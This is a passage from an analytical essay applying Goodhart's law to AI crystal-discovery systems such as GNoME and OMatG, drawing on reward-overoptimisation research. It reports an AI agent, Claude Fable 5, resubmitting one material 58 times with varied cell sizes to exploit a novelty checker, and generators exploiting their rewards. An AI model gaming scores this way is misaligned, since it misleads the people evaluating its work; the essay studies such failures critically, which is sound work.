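The regressional kind comes from noise. Choosing items that score high on an imperfect measure also selects for favourable errors, so the items achieve less of the goal than their scores indicate. This is the winner's curse, and the selection of underestimated energies fits it almost exactly. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an introduction to theoretical problems about AI agents, suggests it is the easiest kind to overcome, because Bayes' rule predicts the shortfall. The two views are compatible, because Kang and colleagues could forecast how many of a potential's hits would be false, but that forecast would not identify which ones.

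In the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, selection moves into a region where the earlier relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change of regime if the proxy follows a different rule there. Sparse hulls come close to this, because a low energy above hull is much weaker evidence of stability there, and in one run training moved OMatG's output towards them. The match is imperfect because the rule in Manheim and Garrabrant's model changes at extreme values of the measure, whereas on a sparse hull even an ordinary value near zero is misleading.

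An extremal effect can also arise because the proxy leaves out a term that is small in familiar cases and large elsewhere. If disorder is a Goodhart effect at all, it is of this kind. The missing term is entropy, which matters little for most ordered compounds but probably outweighs the energy gained by ordering in TbSmSeO₂ at furnace temperatures. But selection doesn't cause the misleading score, since TbSmSeO₂ would have the same score if it had been calculated for any other reason. GNoME's exclusion of known compositions may also explain more of the disorder in its list than selection for low energy does.

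In the causal kind of Goodhart's law, someone intervenes on a variable directly, and the change breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Novelty checks based on formulas are an example. When chemists make a new compound, it usually has a new formula, so a formula missing from the databases was once a fair sign of a new compound. But a program can start by writing the formula. Swapping one rare earth for another gives a new formula whether or not the product differs from a known solid solution.

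Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a causal effect is a wind farm whose windmills change the wind speeds its planners relied on. GNoME similarly changed the hull by adding 381,000 crystals to it. This was not a Goodhart effect, however, because a fuller hull makes computed stability a more accurate measure if the new energies are right.

In the adversarial kind, an agent with different goals causes the collapse. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the money. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent raises its score by changing a variable that the people setting the reward had treated as fixed or not noticed. Claude Fable 5's 58 submissions of one material fit this closely, because the agent varied the cell size, which the novelty checker did not allow for.

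"Adversarial" is the most disputed of the four labels. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that the category is too broad and that its definition refers to agents while the other definitions are statistical. OMatG's repacked metals illustrate the problem. OMatG's network received rewards but never saw the benchmark's rules, so calling it an adversary adds nothing to the extremal explanation. Fable 5 received written instructions and planned submissions around their expected scores, so the label is more informative there, even to someone who doubts that a language model has goals.

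Failures of synthesis don't fit any of the four forms of Goodhart's law well. Even among Sun and colleagues' hypothetical oxides, which nobody had optimised, low energy was not closely linked to whether a material could be made, so there was no close link for optimisation to break.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of these systems often combine three claims. One is that the score was always incomplete, and the evidence is that it fails for many crystals that nobody selected for their scores. About half the phases that Sun and colleagues sampled from the ICSD lie above the hull, although the database lists them as real. This claim applies to every system described here, because they all use the same kind of energy.

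A second claim is that optimisation weakened the link between score and value. Testing this requires applying the same measure, one that is not part of the score, under weaker and stronger optimisation. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to this. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* reports the OMatG figures, and the share in the third row is calculated from its counts.

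| Measurement | Less optimisation | More optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Single-element mSUN hits per 1,000 crystals, OMatG trained on MP20 | 6 before reinforcement learning | 253 with groups of 16 crystals, 307 with groups of 32 |
| The same, OMatG trained on Alexandria | 0 before | 104 after |
| Share of OMatG's mSUN hits that are compounds on well-populated hulls | 78% before | 37% after, without the single-element rule |
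| Stable entries that r²SCAN finds unstable | 14.9% (Materials Project) | 13.0% (GNoME) |
| Compounds classified as probably disordered | 39–47% (Materials Project, no ICSD match) | 80–84% (GNoME) |

The OMatG rows are strong evidence because they compare the same generator before and after training. The number of repacked elements also rose when each crystal competed against 31 others instead of 15, with the total number of crystals held constant. However, each setting was run only once.

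The GNoME rows are much less clear. The r²SCAN figures, even adjusted for composition, are not evidence that GNoME's search favored compounds with unusually large DFT errors. The disorder figures differ a lot, but partly because GNoME's compounds tend to have more elements. A better test would apply the classifier to the candidates that DFT rejected. If it predicted disorder just as often for those, selection for low energy would not be the cause of the difference.

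The third claim is that people overstated what a good score meant. This can be judged from the wording, without further calculation. Cheetham and Seshadri quote the GNoME paper's phrase "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" and point out that polymers, glasses and composites are materials too. Other examples are DeepMind's description of all 736 matches as concurrent work and the A-Lab team's original claim of novelty, since withdrawn.

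Other researchers have been more careful. Zeni and colleagues reported that their TaCr₂O₆ was disordered. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) places crystals from GNoME and MatterGen on a map learned from the history of the ICSD, and warns against treating the positions as novelty scores.

### The case against the Goodhart reading

A defender of GNoME can say that the project did what it set out to do. Merchant and colleagues searched for crystals that DFT would find stable, and by the last round DFT confirmed over 80 per cent of the networks' predictions for modified structures. They did not claim that every entry could be made. Energy above hull is also a sensible first screen, since it removes large numbers of hopeless candidates with little effort, and A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets chosen partly by this measure. On this view,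 the only remaining dispute is whether to call a computed crystal a "discovery" or a "material".

The defender can also object to the label "Goodhart's law". *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind does not seem to be what the law was originally about, and that any natural definition that includes it becomes very broad. Under such a definition, using a bathroom scale with a random error to choose the heaviest of several parcels would be a case of Goodhart's law.

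Much of this defence holds for GNoME. There is good reason to think its score was incomplete and that some descriptions of the results were too generous, but there is little direct evidence that selecting by energy made the score less reliable beyond the ordinary winner's curse. Still, not every objection is about wording. If terbium and samarium mix at random, the ordered TbSmSeO₂ on the list is not a real compound, whatever the entries are called. A first screen is also reasonable only if a second follows, and GNoME's headline total counted candidates that had passed the first.

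The defence fails for generators trained on the score. In the OMatG run without the single-element rule, mSUN hits rose 2.8-fold while the number of compounds rose by a third. Magnesium in a different packing should not count as a new material, even if the meaning of "material" is unsettled. That run meets both of Manheim and Garrabrant's conditions, because the score tracked new compounds fairly well before training and training broke that relationship.

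### When more optimisation lowers the true value

A Goodhart effect can mean that the goal improves less than the score, or that it gets worse. Normally distributed noise alone can cause only the first. In the invented pool of candidates, where the error spread is 30 meV per atom, the formula given earlier implies that choosing a candidate with an estimate 100 meV lower reduces its expected true distance by 88 meV. If the error spread rises to 70 meV, this gain shrinks to 57 meV, but no error spread, however large, would turn it into a loss.

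Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the same relationship to interpret an experiment on language models. A large reward model, a network that scores answers, stood in for human judges. The team used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones and tracked what the large one made of the results. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. When the team generated n answers and kept the one that a small model liked best, the curve followed

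true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised model's output has moved from the original's, and α and β are fitted constants. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Since simple noise cannot make the true score fall, Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, which arise as the output leaves the range on which the small reward model was trained. They excluded adversarial effects because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the score. Four years later, Fable 5's resubmissions came much closer to manipulating the score.

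Their analysis also helps explain why GNoME's design is comparatively safe. In reinforcement learning, dividing the optimisation into k rounds and retraining the reward model on fresh judgements before each one should raise the final true score by

βd ln k

under some simplifying assumptions. The shortfall from ordinary noise stays the same. GNoME retrained its networks on new DFT results over six rounds, whereas CrystalFormer and Chemeleon2 used a fixed potential throughout. The constants come from language models and would not carry over to crystals, but the advantage of checking the proxy where the search has moved should.

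The effect of optimisation also depends on how rare very large errors are. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a reward as true value plus error. If the error is independent of the value and large errors are rare enough (a light tail), optimising harder can raise the true value without limit, provided the value has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward with no more true value than it had at the start. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that, for one family of heavy-tailed errors, higher scores go with lower true value among the highest scores.

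A penalty for moving away from the original generator, like CrystalFormer's, does not solve this. Suppose a generator earns a reward of t on a share c/t of its crystals. That adds about c to the average reward, however large t is. If the error is heavy-tailed, the original generator already produces such crystals often enough that the penalty for raising their share to c/t shrinks towards zero as t grows.

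The DFT check of OMatG's crystals is weak evidence that potentials have heavy-tailed errors. On well-populated hulls, DFT and the UMA potential differed by an average of 16 meV per atom, which would imply a standard deviation of about 20 if the differences were normally distributed. Yet for three of the 67 crystals, the DFT value was more than 110 meV per atom higher, at least five standard deviations. A normal distribution would almost never produce even one such difference. Three cases cannot establish the shape of a tail, and one of them contains ytterbium, for which the reference calculations are inconsistent. Still, they suggest that an unlimited reward for low energy is risky.

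Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this failure. OMatG's developers also bounded the reward, capping it at the hull, but the generator then drifted to compounds on sparse hulls. With a cap, a truly stable crystal and a falsely stable one get the same top reward, so training favours whichever is easier to produce.

The theory does not cover that drift well, because its proofs that true value keeps rising assume that errors are independent of true value. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into the paper, says that its model covers only the regressional kind of Goodhart's law and that the extremal kind is probably more important overall. The discussion there includes an example in which middling options have errors but the best and worst have none. Strong selection then mostly picks middling options whose errors inflate their scores, and the expected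 true value stops rising. Crystal selection has a similar problem if the score is accurate for thoroughly explored hulls and too favorable for sparsely explored ones.

Rewarding low formation energy in OMatG made the crystals less stable. The median crystal ended 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, while the pretrained generator's valid crystals averaged 0.19 in a separate evaluation. Across the saved versions from that run, the correlation between formation energy and distance from the hull was only 0.09 to 0.36, so formation energy could fall without bringing crystals closer to the hull. OMatG's repacked elements are a milder case, because the number of compounds on well-populated hulls still rose, but by far less than the score.

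### Judging AI output by checkable scores

OMatG's developers added their guards one at a time, each after the generator had exploited the previous reward. The bad crystals scored well, so somebody had to look at the output to see that something was wrong. The list of guards therefore records only the exploits that people noticed. The many mixtures of rare earths in the final version's output may be an exploit that nobody noticed.

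As a useful precaution, the team decided before testing the single-element rule to treat more than 15 sparse-hull hits from one family of elements per 1,000 crystals as a sign of a new exploit by the generator. The largest family reached 11, but this kind of check can detect only the failures that its designers anticipate.

Experts can catch others quickly. Cheetham and Seshadri could see that TbSmF₃₀ was implausible without a new calculation, but they examined only 250 entries of GNoME Explorer because reading all 2,047 would have taken too long. At five minutes an entry, the full list of 384,870 would take about 32,000 hours, or 16 working years. The notation also slowed the work. One formula appears as Ac(ErB₈)₃, which a chemist would more easily recognise as one of the well-known hexaborides if it were written AcEr₃(B₆)₄.

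Experts could estimate how reliable the list is by checking a random sample. A sample of 400 entries would give the share they doubt to within about five percentage points, and would take 33 hours to check at five minutes per entry. Cheetham and Seshadri's random sample had ten entries. If DeepMind had commissioned a larger sample before publication, it could have reported an expert's estimate beside the computed total.

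The same gap appears in other uses of AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. It discusses AI that does AI research, where most evaluations use tasks that a program can grade. AI has improved rapidly on those tasks, but when agents carried out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Material Discovery Bench had a similar split. Its agents produced hundreds of candidates, but only one recipe was rated plausible.

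Crystals are easier to check than research papers because a laboratory can often determine whether a compound exists. Part of the difficulty is therefore the expense of testing. A compound's usefulness and originality are more open-ended questions because they depend on what engineers need and what chemists already know.

Checkable scores can also understate value. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do, because they favour tasks that are precisely specified and easy to grade. A search that kept only crystals on the hull would reject the ferroelectric form of hafnium oxide and perhaps every metal–organic framework. Auditors would miss these mistakes if they sampled only the accepted crystals, so they should also sample the rejected ones.
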